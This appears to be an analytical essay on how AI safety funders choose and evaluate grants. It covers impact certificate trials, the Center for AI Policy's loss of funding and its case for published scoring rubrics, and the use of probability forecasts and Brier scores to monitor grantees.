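Investors were bad at predicting what the judges would want. They put the most money, $8,000, into subsidies for a prediction market that the judges did not much value. Nobody invested in the Base Rate Times, a website that presents forecasts like a newspaper, because its creator wanted investors to value it at $20,000. He built it with his own money, and the judges later thought it was worth $6,000. Alexander rated the trial 4 out of 10, while Manifund gave it a 6 in a comment on Astral Codex Ten.

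In 2024 Manifund ran an impact certificate market alongside ACX Grants, Alexander's grants programme. Alexander gave $1.35 million to 33 projects directly, and applicants he had turned down could look for investors on the market. Most of the obviously good projects already had money, so the market suffered from adverse selection. Five funders, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, agreed to consider buying certificates in 2025. They would value a successful project as if its success had been certain from the start. A funder that would have granted $20,000 for a 50% chance of success should therefore pay $40,000 once the project succeeded.

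Investors put about $50,000 into 12 projects with a combined valuation of about $200,000, so they bought roughly a quarter of the credit. About $17,000 of this came from one donor, who gave 24 volunteers $500 each to invest and one of them an extra $5,000. Any profits could go only to charity. The market was therefore a weak test of whether people who risk their own money choose better projects.

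| Trial | Money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting projects, 2023 | $33,220 invested, about $31,000 paid out | 3 of 18 projects made a profit |
| Projects for users of Manifold, a prediction-market company, 2023–24 | $16,000 paid to 12 projects | The best projects had no investors at the start |
| Essays for ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China, 2024 | $6,000 in prizes | No investors |
| ACX Grants market, 2024 | About $50,000 invested | 12 projects funded, with payments due in 2025 |

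Manifund also tried to use certificates for Open Philanthropy's AI essay contest, but none of the winning essays came through its site. In an earlier contest, only 3 of the 20 valid entries were new, according to Impact Markets' *Summer 2022 EA Forum Contest*, so it mostly rewarded articles that people had already written.

Manifund (2024) wrote that it was "less excited by impact certs than before", because investors were hard to find and certificates had not led to better funding decisions. It thought a simple prize would have worked just as well for the Manifold projects. But by 2026 it hoped to bring certificates to AI safety. The trials give donors little reason to expect that even a large market with generous buyers would choose projects better than grantmakers do, though they don't rule it out.

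### Judging safety work afterwards

Alexander argues that it is easier to see which projects worked than to predict which ones will, and gives penicillin as an example. But his judges often disagreed about how much the forecasting projects were worth. One judge valued a project to build an impact market for journalism in India at $50,000, while the median valuation was $1,000. Alexander estimated that the Maryland course might be worth $100,000 if a few students went on to give generously or take useful jobs, but most judges valued it at $5,000 to $10,000.

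AI safety has few results as clear as penicillin. A later funder can see whether a team finished its work, whether a result held up and whether other researchers use a tool, but usually not whether any of this made a catastrophe less likely. Outsiders still can't tell why MIRI's past research failed.

Investors have less reason to choose good projects if the funder who pays for results later can't reliably tell which projects succeeded. Suppose this funder pays $1 million for every project it considers a success. One project has a 10% chance of succeeding, and another has none. If the funder recognises 90% of successes and mistakes 5% of failures for successes, investors will pay up to $135,000 for the first project and $50,000 for the second. If it recognises only 60% of successes and mistakes 40% of failures for successes, they will pay up to $420,000 for the first and $400,000 for the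 second, so they have almost no reason to prefer the better project.

The longer a funder waits for clearer evidence, the less the eventual payment is worth to investors now. If the $1 million payment were twenty years away, a 10% chance of it would be worth only about $15,000 to an investor who wanted a 10% annual return. To attract investors, the funder would have to pay within a few years, when it might have little evidence besides papers, users and later grants. Investors would then look for projects that do well on these proxy measures.

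Retroactive funding therefore suits tools and datasets better than open-ended research, since a funder can check whether people use them. It could also encourage small funders to back projects before others do. Manifund complains of "funder chicken", in which each funder waits for another to pay. One commenter proposed that when a large funder supports a project, part of its grant should repay whoever funded the project earlier. A small funder that had given $50,000 could then grant the same money again, so it would have a reason to back projects that Coefficient was likely to fund later. This would speed up those projects but wouldn't help good work that Coefficient will never like.

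Individuals can also offer their past grants for sale. *Being an individual alignment grantmaker* describes a donor who gave about $40,000 to AI alignment in a year, committed about $200,000 over the next two years, and said in advance that they planned to sell the credit once it was clearer which grants had produced something valuable.

Manifund's plan to give proven regrantors larger budgets is a milder way of paying for past results. It doesn't require certificates, but Manifund would still have to tell skill from luck. Its 22 regrantors have made about 15 grants each on average. Suppose one regrantor's grants succeed 10% of the time and another's 5%. After 15 grants each, the better regrantor will have more successes only 56% of the time, and the worse one will have more 18% of the time. With so few grants, Manifund would probably learn more from rereading the reasons its regrantors gave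 at the time and checking which reasons turned out to be right.

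## The Center for AI Policy and funding criteria that applicants could not see

Manifund's regrantors publish their reasons for the grants they make, but funders seldom explain a refusal in detail, even to the applicant. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington group that lobbied Congress for AI safety laws, asked most of the field's main funders for money for 2025. Those funders turned it down, and by June 2025 it had stopped operating. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, argued that the funders had never told him what they wanted.

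This account comes from him alone, and his organisation had just lost its funding. He sent a draft to the five largest institutional funders a week before publishing it, and he reproduced the refusals from Open Philanthropy and Longview Philanthropy. He is therefore probably right about what they wrote to him, but he couldn't know what they had said to one another.

### How CAIP ran out of money

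CAIP started in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had worked in politics. According to *Introducing the Center for AI Policy*, CAIP's first money came from private donors and from Lightspeed Grants, which Jaan Tallinn funded. CAIP drafted a model law that would require independent audits of the most advanced AI systems and let a small government office block a system's release if its audit looked inadequate. In under two years it held 406 meetings with congressional offices, hosted 20 events and appeared in 46 news items. Green-Lowe says that three offices accepted CAIP's edits to their draft bills, though none of those bills passed.

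CAIP raised money easily in 2024, when several donors gave six-figure sums after a half-hour call. Green-Lowe found that it took him about 80 hours to hire someone and about one hour to raise the money for a year of that person's salary. He had a full team of ten by January 2025, and then funding fell by more than half. By May CAIP had about $150,000 left and was spending $133,000 a month. Green-Lowe denies that he planned badly, saying the team had seemed modest for the money available in 2024. But CAIP had nothing close to a six-month reserve, which would have been about $800,000.

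A former CAIP researcher was more critical of the organisation, saying it hired too fast, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise. Disagreements about strategy contributed to two founding members leaving early. People who knew the funders told the researcher that CAIP's own shortcomings were the main reason for its trouble, though none of them thought it had done more harm than good.

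CAIP's legal status also made it harder to fund. It was a 501(c)(4), a type of American nonprofit that can lobby much more freely than an ordinary charity but whose donors get no tax deduction. Many foundations can't give to such groups, and ordinary charities can pass on only limited amounts. Manifund was willing to pass on at least $50,000 if CAIP raised that much on its site, but wasn't sure it could pass on the full $400,000 CAIP sought.

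### What the funders told CAIP

Open Philanthropy wrote that it thought highly of CAIP's policy ideas and that CAIP's lobbying record was better than it had first believed. But it applied an "especially high bar" to 501(c)(4) groups, because few donors will fund them. It also doubted CAIP's political skills and thought CAIP's strengths lay in work an ordinary charity could do.

By then Open Philanthropy had published its *Request for proposals* on AI governance, which lists six considerations that the funder weighs "holistically", without scores.

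| Consideration | What Open Philanthropy asks | Did the refusal mention it? |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of change | Would the planned work plausibly reduce catastrophic risk from AI? | Perhaps, in saying that CAIP's strengths did not match its activities |
| Track record | Has the applicant done similar work well, or shown promise? | Yes, the lobbying record |
| Strategic judgment | Does the applicant decide well under uncertainty? | Not by name, though doubts about political skill may belong here |
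| Project risks | Does the applicant know what could go wrong? | No |
| Cost-effectiveness | Is the budget reasonable for the goals? | Perhaps, in saying that the counterfactual impact was too low |
| Scale | Is the sum suitable? A first grant is typically $200,000 to $2 million a year | No; CAIP's budget of $1.6 million was within the range |

Green-Lowe finds possible references to three of the six criteria (theory of change, track record and cost-effectiveness) and none to the others. More importantly, the list omits the higher bar for 501(c)(4) groups. Lobbying isn't among the call's six subject areas either, and Open Philanthropy may not have judged CAIP under this call. The list also came too late for CAIP's early plans, since *Announcing Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy RFP* dates from July 2024 and CAIP had made its first professional hires the winter before.

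Longview wrote that CAIP was doing good work, but that Longview knew of more promising opportunities in AI policy than its donors could pay for. The Long-Term Future Fund sent a standard refusal in March 2024, saying it had too many applications to give feedback. Green-Lowe later got three of its managers to talk. One said he knew too little about CAIP to have a strong view. Another, who had worked at CAIP until February 2024, thought political advocacy was generally unpromising and was unimpressed by CAIP's results. He repeatedly offered to write up his objections but never did. The third worried that CAIP was blurring the difference between unreliable AI and AI that could kill everyone, and that it would become less candid to gain influence. Green-Lowe pointed to three recent articles in which CAIP had been open about the risk of extinction, and got no direct answer.

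The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had supported CAIP before, sent CAIP anonymous comments from its assessors and allowed one round of questions. One assessor had mainly deferred to people in Washington. Another thought there were more excellent policy groups than there was money to fund. Some thought other groups had done more to change policy but didn't say which changes they meant.

CAIP could have addressed the worry about candour by changing what it published, but it could have done nothing about an assessor who relied on unnamed people or a manager who thought lobbying was pointless.

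Other donors also needed to know the funders' reasons. When Green-Lowe appealed to the public in May 2025, one reader gave $10,000 and another warned of adverse selection. If the funders had said publicly that they hardly ever pay for lobbying, small donors would have known that the refusals revealed little about CAIP. They would have had a good reason to stay away if the funders had instead said they did not trust CAIP's management.

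### The case for written criteria

Green-Lowe says that grantees can't plan when objectives are vague. He still doesn't know how many bills Open Philanthropy thought CAIP should have improved for $2 million, or how many meetings it should have held. If funders had told him in 2023, he might have said the budget was too small and turned the job down, which would have saved them the money. Or he might have changed CAIP's work to meet their expectations.

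He also argues that funders who don't write down what they expect can't learn which of their methods for choosing grants work. They can't wait to see whether a catastrophe happens, so they have to pick an earlier sign of success and check for it. Longview says it attaches numerical predictions to the grants it recommends, but Green-Lowe couldn't find out whether it had made any about CAIP.

Finally, he suspects that grantmakers favour people like themselves. He looked up the staff of five funders and counted the equivalent of 19 academic-style researchers and 5 political advocates. He reached the total of 5 by counting one clear advocate in full, five borderline cases as half each, and ten people with slight experience as 15% each. The count is good evidence that few grantmakers had lobbied for a living, but weaker evidence that they undervalue lobbying, because career lobbyists might well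 overvalue it.

### How a scoring rubric works

Green-Lowe's remedy is a rubric, a written list of criteria that states how many points each is worth and what an applicant must do to earn them. He had used rubrics for five years at HomeBase, which refereed annual grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 counties in the western United States. Applicants learned the goals, the budget and the scoring method before they applied. The evaluators counted results where they could and otherwise described in detail what they wanted, and a panel of independent judges then decided which parts of that description each applicant had achieved. The scores were public, and federal law required the whole procedure.

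A programme that moved homeless people quickly into housing could earn up to 3 points for enrolling its clients in health insurance, up to 8 for providing as many apartments as it had pledged, and up to 2 for helping them raise their incomes. The two programmes below are invented, and the table assumes that points rise in proportion to results.

| Criterion | Programme A | Points | Programme B | Points |
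|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clients with health insurance (3) | 90% | 2.7 | 60% | 1.8 |
| Apartments provided, out of 50 pledged (8) | 40 | 6.4 | 50 | 8.0 |
| Clients with higher incomes (2) | 50% | 1.0 | 20% | 0.4 |
| Total (13) | | 10.1 | | 10.2 |

Programme B wins narrowly because apartments account for most of the points. If insurance were worth 8 points and apartments 3, Programme A would win by 10.6 to 8.2. With a rubric, someone still has to decide how much an apartment matters compared with health insurance, but they decide it once and in public, where others can object.

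Green-Lowe would let a grantmaker who thinks Programme A deserves the money choose it after writing down why the scores are misleading. He expects this to discipline people who would otherwise fund whatever appeals to them, since most would be reluctant to claim falsely in writing that a favourite had met a criterion. He estimates that Open Philanthropy could have spent $600,000 a year on designing and explaining rubrics, or about half a percent of the money it granted for AI governance.

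### Would advocates game the scores?

One grantmaker told Green-Lowe that if funders scored advocates on their congressional meetings, advocates might arrange hundreds of useless ones with staffers who have no say over AI. Green-Lowe replied that the funder can also score the quality of the meetings, and keep adding factors until the score reasonably reflects what it wants. When he evaluated shelters, he counted the people sleeping in beds and checked that the beds were clean, large enough and made of suitable materials. He also argues that a restaurant that washes its dishes to please an inspector still has clean dishes. He accepts that Goodhart's law has some effect, but thinks that with a five-page rubric and a $1 million grant, cheating is usually more trouble than it's worth.

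Even the housing rubric is easy to cheat. Programme A lost points because it pledged 50 apartments and delivered 40. If it had pledged only 40, it would have scored 11.7 and won without housing anyone else. An evaluator can fix this by also giving points for larger pledges, because apartments are easy to count and the funder is paying to house people.

Influence on legislation is much harder to score. A meeting is at most a step towards a law, and only the staffer knows whether it changed anything. Green-Lowe himself says that Congress finds it easier to humour unwelcome groups than to offend them by refusing to meet. Edits to a bill are better evidence, but he couldn't name the offices that had accepted CAIP's edits without breaking Washington's norms. A funder would have had trouble checking that the edits were accepted, or noticing if another group took credit for the same edit.

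A quality score also has to favor useful meetings enough to offset their higher cost. CAIP's $2 million comes to about $5,000 per meeting, ignoring everything else it did. Suppose a useful meeting costs that much and a useless one costs $500. With $100,000, an advocate can hold 20 useful meetings or 200 useless ones. If judges award five points for a useful meeting and one for a useless one, the useful meetings earn 100 points and the useless ones 200. For the useful meetings to score higher, judges would have to value each at more than ten times a useless one, and be able to tell them apart without having attended either.

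CAIP's strategy was especially unsuited to yearly scores. CAIP wanted Congress to know and trust it when a disaster or a popular movement made lawmakers act, and nobody can measure that trust beforehand. Holmstrom and Milgrom's contractor neglected care because the bonus was for speed, and an advocate who earns points for meetings and press mentions has the same reason to neglect trust. Adding more measures doesn't help if none of them measures trust. The former CAIP researcher complained that funders already favoured groups with quick, concrete outputs over ambitious advocacy, and Green-Lowe's rubric could easily strengthen that preference.

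His answer to Goodhart's law therefore applies only in part. A funder could sensibly give points for things that are hard to fake, such as staff with years of experience in Congress or a well-drafted bill, but it should give few or none for the number of meetings.

### Uncertain estimates and varied judgement

The Long-Term Future Fund manager who had worked at CAIP once suggested comparing projects by how many "micro-dooms" they averted, each a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. A project that lowered the chance by 0.01 percentage points would avert 100 of them. By 2025 he had decided that estimates were so hard to get right that grantmakers mostly had to rely on their best qualitative judgement, and he believed most of his colleagues agreed.

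Green-Lowe thinks rough numbers are still better than none, and he may be right. Suppose a grantmaker estimates that a lobbying grant would avert 10 micro-dooms and that a research grant of the same size would avert 3, and that nine in ten such estimates are within a factor of ten of the truth. If the errors are independent, the lobbying grant is better about 73% of the time. That is much better than chance, provided the grantmaker didn't choose the numbers to fit an existing preference.

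He goes too far when he argues that grantmakers who can't estimate even the order of magnitude of a project's effect should stop choosing between individual grants and instead fund every plausible project in the most effective category, which he says is advocacy. They would need the same kind of estimate to know which category is most effective. They can also recognise a badly run organisation without knowing how much a well-run one would reduce the risk.

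Another manager defended the Long-Term Future Fund's lack of common criteria. He said the fund deliberately chose managers with different principles, and he doubted that any well-functioning fund had formal criteria. His own principles were scattered across many forum comments, which he said would be a pain to stitch together. The fund's managers scored applications, but each gave one overall number without saying what went into it.

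Green-Lowe had a good answer to this. Several foundations publish rubrics, and a fund that wants variety can have each grantmaker publish their own. Applicants could then see that one manager cares most about candour and another about experience, though they still wouldn't know who would read their application. The fund would keep its range of opinions, which it might lose if everyone had to use the same rubric.

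### What it costs to explain a refusal

Funders' usual excuse for giving applicants little feedback is lack of time. The Long-Term Future Fund received enough applications in early 2023 that spending half an hour on feedback for each rejection would have taken its part-time managers nearly 30 hours a month. One grantmaker told Green-Lowe that few qualified people want to do the job full time, so funders can't easily solve the problem by hiring.

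Grantmakers' time has become more valuable since then. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimated that perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide do the job, and expected them soon to direct more than $1 billion a year. At $1 billion, each would be responsible for an average of $17 million to $33 million. If they all worked full time, each hour spent on refusal letters would displace decisions about $9,000 to $19,000 in grants.

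That is a good reason to keep most refusals short. Open Philanthropy did not plan to give feedback on most expressions of interest, which seems fair because it asked people to spend no more than an hour on them and aimed to reply within three weeks. But CAIP had been sending Open Philanthropy information for months, and ten people's jobs depended on the answer. An applicant who has put in that much work deserves a fuller explanation, and there are few enough such applicants that a funder could write one for each. Green-Lowe says he wouldn't expect letters if funders published their criteria and showed applicants their scores.

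### What Open Philanthropy advised its own staff

Open Philanthropy has published some of the guidance it gave its program officers on dealing with grantees. The guidance describes three problems that all come from the power money gives a funder over the people it talks to.

- Grantees often keep criticism to themselves because they fear losing money. Program officers should therefore volunteer criticisms of their own work, survey grantees anonymously, and seek out people who are habitually blunt or too powerful to care what a funder thinks. They might also ask what someone would say when complaining about Open Philanthropy at the water cooler.
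- Casual remarks can distort plans. If a program officer says that some activity would be good, a grantee may return with a major proposal for it, even when the grantee has better information and thinks it a bad idea. The officer should make clear that a passing thought is only that, and that the grantee's judgement comes first.
- People mistake interest for a promise. Grant investigators therefore need approval from the decision-makers before they express "strong interest". Sometimes they should say openly that they won't comment on their level of interest, because they don't want anyone to plan around it yet.

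The guidance concludes that staff should be open by default and try to make sure people know their real chances of getting or renewing a grant and the criteria for the decision. Open Philanthropy thought that false hopes and mistrust did more damage than bluntness, though it wasn't sure it had found the right approach.

This supports much of Green-Lowe's case. CAIP had hired staff on the basis of one year of generous funding, and an early warning that Open Philanthropy held lobbying groups to a higher standard might have made it more cautious. Knowing that a funder rarely pays for lobbying wouldn't help applicants game its evaluation. Funders could publish such limits, along with how much money they have and when they will decide, and lose very little.

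The same guidance is also a reason not to publish points for particular activities. If a passing remark can make a grantee change its plans, a table that awards five points for congressional meetings will do so far more reliably. Several groups might then hold more meetings even though each knew of something better to do, and the harm would be greatest if the table came from the largest funder in the field. Green-Lowe says that outsiders can improve written criteria by criticising them, but the people who know most about lobbying are hoping for grants and have the most to lose by objecting. He published his own critique only after the main funders had refused him.

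### Since 2025

Open Philanthropy has not moved towards rubrics since it became Coefficient Giving. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance kept the six considerations, the holistic judgement and the policy on feedback until the call closed on 25 January 2026. Coefficient then assigned more of its staff to look for gaps in the field themselves. It will probably open more calls but hasn't decided when. A founder whom Coefficient approaches can ask directly what it wants, which is better than reading a rubric. But anyone it doesn't approach now has less information about its criteria than CAIP had.

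One argument for this change is that sorting applications matters less than finding outstanding projects. Stein-Perlman (2026), in *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, says that most of the value comes from projects many times better than the funder's minimum standard, not from telling apart those close to it. Suppose a better rubric moves $1 million from a project 0.9 times as good as the standard to one 1.1 times as good. The gain is worth $200,000 of grants at the standard. Moving the same sum from a project at the standard to one ten times as good gains $9 million, or 45 times as much. This comparison assumes that grantmakers can recognise such projects, and Green-Lowe complained that they had no way to check whether they could.

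*What's wrong with grantmaking* proposes that funders give applicants even more information than a rubric contains, by publishing detailed project plans that applicants compete to carry out. A commenter replied that people often do better work on their own ideas. Such plans would suit building a database better than running a lobbying campaign, which has to change whenever Congress changes.

Funders have done more about Green-Lowe's complaint that they lacked political experience. Open Philanthropy hired a specialist in April 2025, shortly after its final decision on CAIP, and Longview advertised for one that June. Green-Lowe welcomed both moves but thought them too small and too late.

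## Targets with probabilities: checking grants after the money is sent

Green-Lowe wanted funders to write down how they choose grantees, while Jack Lewars, who advises wealthy donors, wants them to write down what each grant should achieve and check later whether it did. In *AI governance work needs much better monitoring*, Lewars (2026) suggests that the donor and grantee agree on a few outcomes before the grant is paid, and that the grantee estimate the probability of each. Once a year, they would mark which outcomes have happened, keeping the failures in the record.

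Lewars sells this kind of advice. His firm, Ultra Philanthropy, employs a specialist who draws up such plans, and he recommends that donors who give more than $1 million a year hire a consultant or an advisory firm to do it. In *How not to fundraise from Anthropic staff*, he writes that donors inside AI companies have begun sending him large global health gifts to place. His evidence is cases from his own practice, and he doesn't compare grantees that had such a plan with grantees that didn't. But the method is simple enough that donors can judge it for themselves.

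### Activities, outputs and outcomes

One grantee reported to a client of Lewars that its project had made 20 policy recommendations. When pressed, it said that only four had gone into effect, even partly. Four may be a good result, since one useful law can justify a whole grant. But the donor had not asked how many took effect, and the grantee had not volunteered that number.

Lewars separates activities, outputs and outcomes. Activities are things a project does, such as writing briefs or holding conferences. Outputs are what the activities produce, in this case the 20 recommendations. Outcomes are improvements that follow, such as a legislature passing a bill. The Center for AI Policy's 406 meetings with congressional offices were activities. Lewars says that projects very often report activities and outputs as if they were outcomes, and that donors should not accept this.

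Lewars cites a survey by Future Matters, a Berlin think tank and non-profit consultancy whose work includes AI safety. It found that 13 of 22 major donors who earn to give (work in well-paid jobs in order to donate) couldn't tell whether AI governance work achieves anything. The 13 included four of the six who worked at leading AI companies. Even if Future Matters had picked the 22 at random, the share of all such donors who couldn't tell could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%.

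Future Matters blames a lack of legibility, which Lewars defines as how easily a funder can assess someone "using the tools the funder already trusts". Lewars himself faults the donors, who could have asked better questions. He is right about the 20 recommendations, where one question was enough. But a donor can know exactly which laws a group influenced without knowing whether those laws made anyone safer, so better reports would probably not have satisfied all 13.

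One commenter on Lewars's post used an AI model to draft indicators for different kinds of AI governance group. A research group could count the definitions from its publications that appear in a law, an advocacy group could track whether a provision it drafted survives amendment, and a training group could count the people it places in government. Lewars thought the list was a decent start but wanted evidence that the people placed had any influence. He recalled an organisation proudly reporting that someone it had placed had written a memo for the National Security Council on an AI safety decision. The administration had ignored the memo and done the opposite about a week before the organisation reported this.

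He also suggests calling congressional staff to ask how influential a group has been. A funder could have checked the Center for AI Policy this way, since the group couldn't publicly name the offices that had accepted its edits. Staff might not have answered frankly, but one or two calls would have taken very little effort.

### A grant with four targets

Suppose a donor is considering a one-year grant to a group that works on reporting AI accidents. The group proposes four targets. The table shows two sets of probabilities the group might give, one careful and one boastful, and what then happened.

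| Target | Careful | Boastful | Did it happen? | Squared gap, careful | Squared gap, boastful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A member of Congress introduces a bill with the group's wording | 90% | 90% | Yes | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| A federal agency adopts the group's definition of a serious AI accident | 60% | 90% | Yes | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| A state passes a law to protect whistleblowers at AI companies | 30% | 80% | No | 0.09 | 0.64 |
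| Congress pays for a public database of AI accidents | 20% | 70% | No | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| Expected successes, actual successes and Brier scores | 2.0 | 3.3 | 2 | 0.075 | 0.288 |

The expected number of successes is the sum of the probabilities. The careful group expected two successes and got two, while the boastful group expected 3.3. The last two columns are used to calculate the Brier score, the usual measure of a forecaster's accuracy. It is the average of the squared gaps between forecast and result, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0, so lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25, which is still better than the boastful group's score.

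The probabilities are useful even before the year starts. A fundraiser's pitch might list all four targets as things the grant will make possible. If the careful probabilities are right and the targets are independent, the chance of meeting all four is only 3%. Lewars likes to get the probabilities from the staff who will do the work, because they are less inclined than the fundraisers to promise everything.

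But a single year's score is weak evidence. Even if the careful probabilities are exactly right, the inflated ones would get the better score 29% of the time by luck. With four similar targets a year for five years, that would happen only about 3% of the time. Most donors don't follow a grantee for that long, but a funder with many grants could pool the forecasts and at least learn whether its grantees as a whole promise too much.

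Written probabilities also settle later arguments about what a grant was expected to achieve. When Sempere evaluated the Long-Term Future Fund's early grants, he had to judge for himself what people had expected of each one. Under hits-based giving, the donor and the grantee can agree beforehand that failure is likely. Lewars is happy with a plan in which one target in eight succeeds, as long as both sides knew the odds. A grantee with eight independent targets, each with a one-in-eight chance of success, has a 34% chance of missing them all, so a year without successes would be weak evidence against it.

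### How a grantee could still game it

The Brier score rewards honesty in one respect. If the true chance of success is p and the grantee says q, its expected score on that target is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right doesn't depend on what the grantee says, and the second is smallest when q equals p. A grantee that wants the best score should therefore say what it believes, but it also wants the grant. Raising a forecast from 30% to 50% adds only 0.04 to the expected score for that target, which a grantee may accept for a better chance at $500,000. The donor can discourage exaggeration by looking at past scores before renewing, although a grantee that doubts it will survive the year without the money may exaggerate anyway.

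If donors reward good Brier scores, the easiest way for a group to score well is to promise very little. A group that chooses four targets it is 95% sure of has an expected score of about 0.05, which is better than the careful group's 0.175 in the table. Lewars looks more closely at any target with a 95% chance, since it may be too easy or not worth much. That helps, but the donor has to know enough about the work to recognise a trivial target.

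A grantee can also be very good at predicting things that don't matter. An organisation that has run a monthly webinar for five years can probably predict attendance accurately. Its forecasting record would look better than that of a group trying to change a law, but the donor couldn't tell from it whether anyone had learned anything from the webinars.

The worst problem is that grantees influence the results they forecast. In the table, the careful group gave the accident database a 20% chance. If it fails, the squared gap is 0.04, and if it succeeds, the gap is 0.64. A group that cared only about its score would therefore stop working on the database. Brier scores suit weather forecasters because forecasters can't influence the weather. A funder can use the scores to learn how far to trust a grantee's estimates, but it shouldn't pay grantees for good scores, and it should welcome an unlikely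 success even though it worsens the score.

Asking both the grantee and the grantmaker for probabilities would reduce some of these problems. The grantee knows more about the project but also has more reason to exaggerate. If the grantee gives a bill a 70% chance of passing and the grantmaker gives it 20%, they should discuss the gap before the money is sent, since one may know something the other doesn't.

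### Success that somebody else caused

Lewars gives in full one real plan that his firm and a climate advocacy group agreed on in 2025. The group put a 25% chance on protecting loan subsidies at the Department of Energy, and 60% on keeping tax credits for advanced geothermal and nuclear power through at least 2029. It gave a bill on measuring the emissions of industrial goods a 20% chance in the House and 30% in the Senate. It gave a bipartisan bill to speed up permits for new projects a 65% chance of passing, in slim or full form.

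These are much better targets than the number of meetings held. Most are easy to mark, and Lewars thinks the plan would take less than ten minutes to report on. But some targets aren't due until as late as 2029, so several yearly reviews would have to leave them open. Large industries also lobby for faster permits, so if that bill passes, the group has forecast well, but the donor still can't tell whether the group made a difference.

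To estimate the grant's counterfactual impact, the donor also needs a forecast of what will happen without the grant. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* (2026) describes an exercise that makes such forecasts for 18 AI safety projects that were seeking money at the end of July 2026. It forecasts one outcome for each project at three donation sizes: zero, part of what the project wants, and enough to meet its goal. For Transluce, a laboratory that builds tools for examining AI models, the outcome is that a leading AI company or a government institute documents the use of Transluce's tools in an official evaluation of a model. Passing citations don't count. The forecast at zero allows for the possibility that other donors will step in.

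Comparing a project's chance of success with and without a donor's money can reverse the donor's choice. Suppose one project has a 60% chance of success without the money and 64% with it, and another goes from 10% to 25% for the same sum. A donor who looks only at the chance of success prefers the first, but the money raises the second project's chance by nearly four times as much. Only one of each project's two forecasts can be checked against what happens, because once a donor has paid in full, nobody can observe what would have happened without the money.

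The exercise leaves out proposals that don't fit its outcome measure, such as the community space Mox and the debate show Doom Debates, which tries to raise awareness of AI risk. That is reasonable in an experiment, but if many donors gave this way, such projects would struggle to raise money for reasons unrelated to their quality.

Forecasts also can't show a donor whether an outcome is worth wanting. Open Philanthropy calls this "sign uncertainty" and says it is often unsure whether reaching a policy goal would be good or bad for society in the long run. Suppose a law has a 70% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 30% chance of doing 20 units of harm. On average, it does one unit of good. If the chance of harm is 35% instead, it does half a unit of harm on average. A grantee that promised the law and delivered it would be rated the same in both cases. Lewars concedes that no monitoring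 plan can settle whether slowing down AI is good.

### How well funders forecast their own grants

When Open Philanthropy approves a grant, its staff often predict the main results. It says it does this to get "silver standard" feedback even where it can't measure its impact. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) analysed the 2,850 predictions recorded up to March 2022 across all the causes Open Philanthropy funded. Staff had scored 743 as true or false, and slightly more than half of those had come true.

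The average Brier score was 0.217, compared with 0.25 for somebody who always says 50%. Open Philanthropy splits the score into three parts:

0.217 = 0.250 + 0.004 − 0.037

The 0.250 reflects how unpredictable the results were, given that about half of the predictions came true. The 0.004 is a tiny penalty for poor calibration, which occurs when, for example, things given a 70% chance happen more or less often than 70% of the time. The 0.037, out of a possible 0.25, is a credit for resolution, the ability to tell likely results from unlikely ones. A forecaster could get about the same credit by sorting the predictions into two equal piles, where 31% of one and 69% of the other came true.

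Staff therefore had a realistic idea of how often things work out, but were much worse at predicting which ones would. For comparison, untrained volunteers in their first year at the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, scored 0.21 on a different set of questions. Most of the staff's forecasts took seconds or minutes. More careful forecasts might have been more accurate, but Prieto wasn't sure they would be worth the time.

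Staff were too confident at the extremes. Events they gave more than a 90% chance happened only slightly more than half the time. There were just eight such predictions, but a well-calibrated forecaster would rarely miss so many of them. Events with an average forecast of 6% happened 12% of the time. Predictions about distant events were no less accurate than predictions about near ones, perhaps because staff made long-range predictions only when they felt confident.

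The record has several weaknesses, most of which Prieto points out. The person who made a prediction usually scored it too. If the grant was up for renewal, they typically scored it while investigating the renewal, when a generous reading would help the case for more money. Staff had marked only 55% of the 1,345 predictions ready to score as true or false, and the rest may have come true at a different rate. Some predictions were also partly about Open Philanthropy itself. One gave an 80% chance that it would want to renew a grant, which could happen even if the grantee achieved nothing.

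Open Philanthropy could have someone else score a random sample of predictions, which would show how much of the good calibration comes from generous scoring. The record is still useful for judging Lewars's plan. Professional grantmakers with years of practice were only modestly able to distinguish results that would happen from those that wouldn't, so donors should not expect much precision from a grantee forecasting for the first time.

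Longview told Green-Lowe that it attaches numerical predictions to its recommendations. Its service for donors who give more than $1 million a year includes impact assessments, according to *Longview is now offering AI grant recommendations to donors*. A donor who considers its advice could reasonably ask to see how its past predictions turned out.

### Where outcomes are countable

GiveWell, which recommends charities that mostly work on health in poor countries, has an easier job because its charities can count the people they reach. In 2024 GiveWell began posting some forecasts about its research and grants on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, where outsiders could make their own predictions. Metaculus and other contributors offered $2,250 in prizes for insightful comments.

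According to Lewars, GiveWell only started reviewing its past grants systematically in 2025 and has done few such reviews. In those reviews, it found that some grants had done much better than its models predicted and others had done worse. So even a funder with good data and a reputation for rigour had been making large mistakes without knowing it.

Suppose GiveWell pays $2 million for a programme that it expects to vaccinate 100,000 children at $20 each, and the programme reaches 125,000. The cost is then $16 per child, which GiveWell can use in its next model. If trials suggest that vaccinating 200 children averts one death, its estimate of the cost per death averted falls from $4,000 to $3,200. An AI governance funder can do only the first half of this calculation. It can learn that a bill passed for less money than it expected, but it has no trial from which to estimate how much risk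 such a bill removes.

AI governance funders should still do the first half. Lewars observes that donors monitor most carefully where they are already fairly sure of the results, as with bed nets, and hardly at all where they are least sure. A funder that can't measure the last step has more reason to check the earlier ones, because a grantee that never got a bill introduced can't have reduced risk through that bill.

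### What reporting costs

Lewars thinks a yearly report should take a grantee about half a day. A commenter who does such work inside an organisation replied that it usually takes longer, even for one funder, and becomes very time-consuming when several funders each negotiate their own indicators. If six funders each want a yearly report that takes two days, a small group spends twelve working days a year on reporting, instead of the two it would spend if the funders accepted a shared report.

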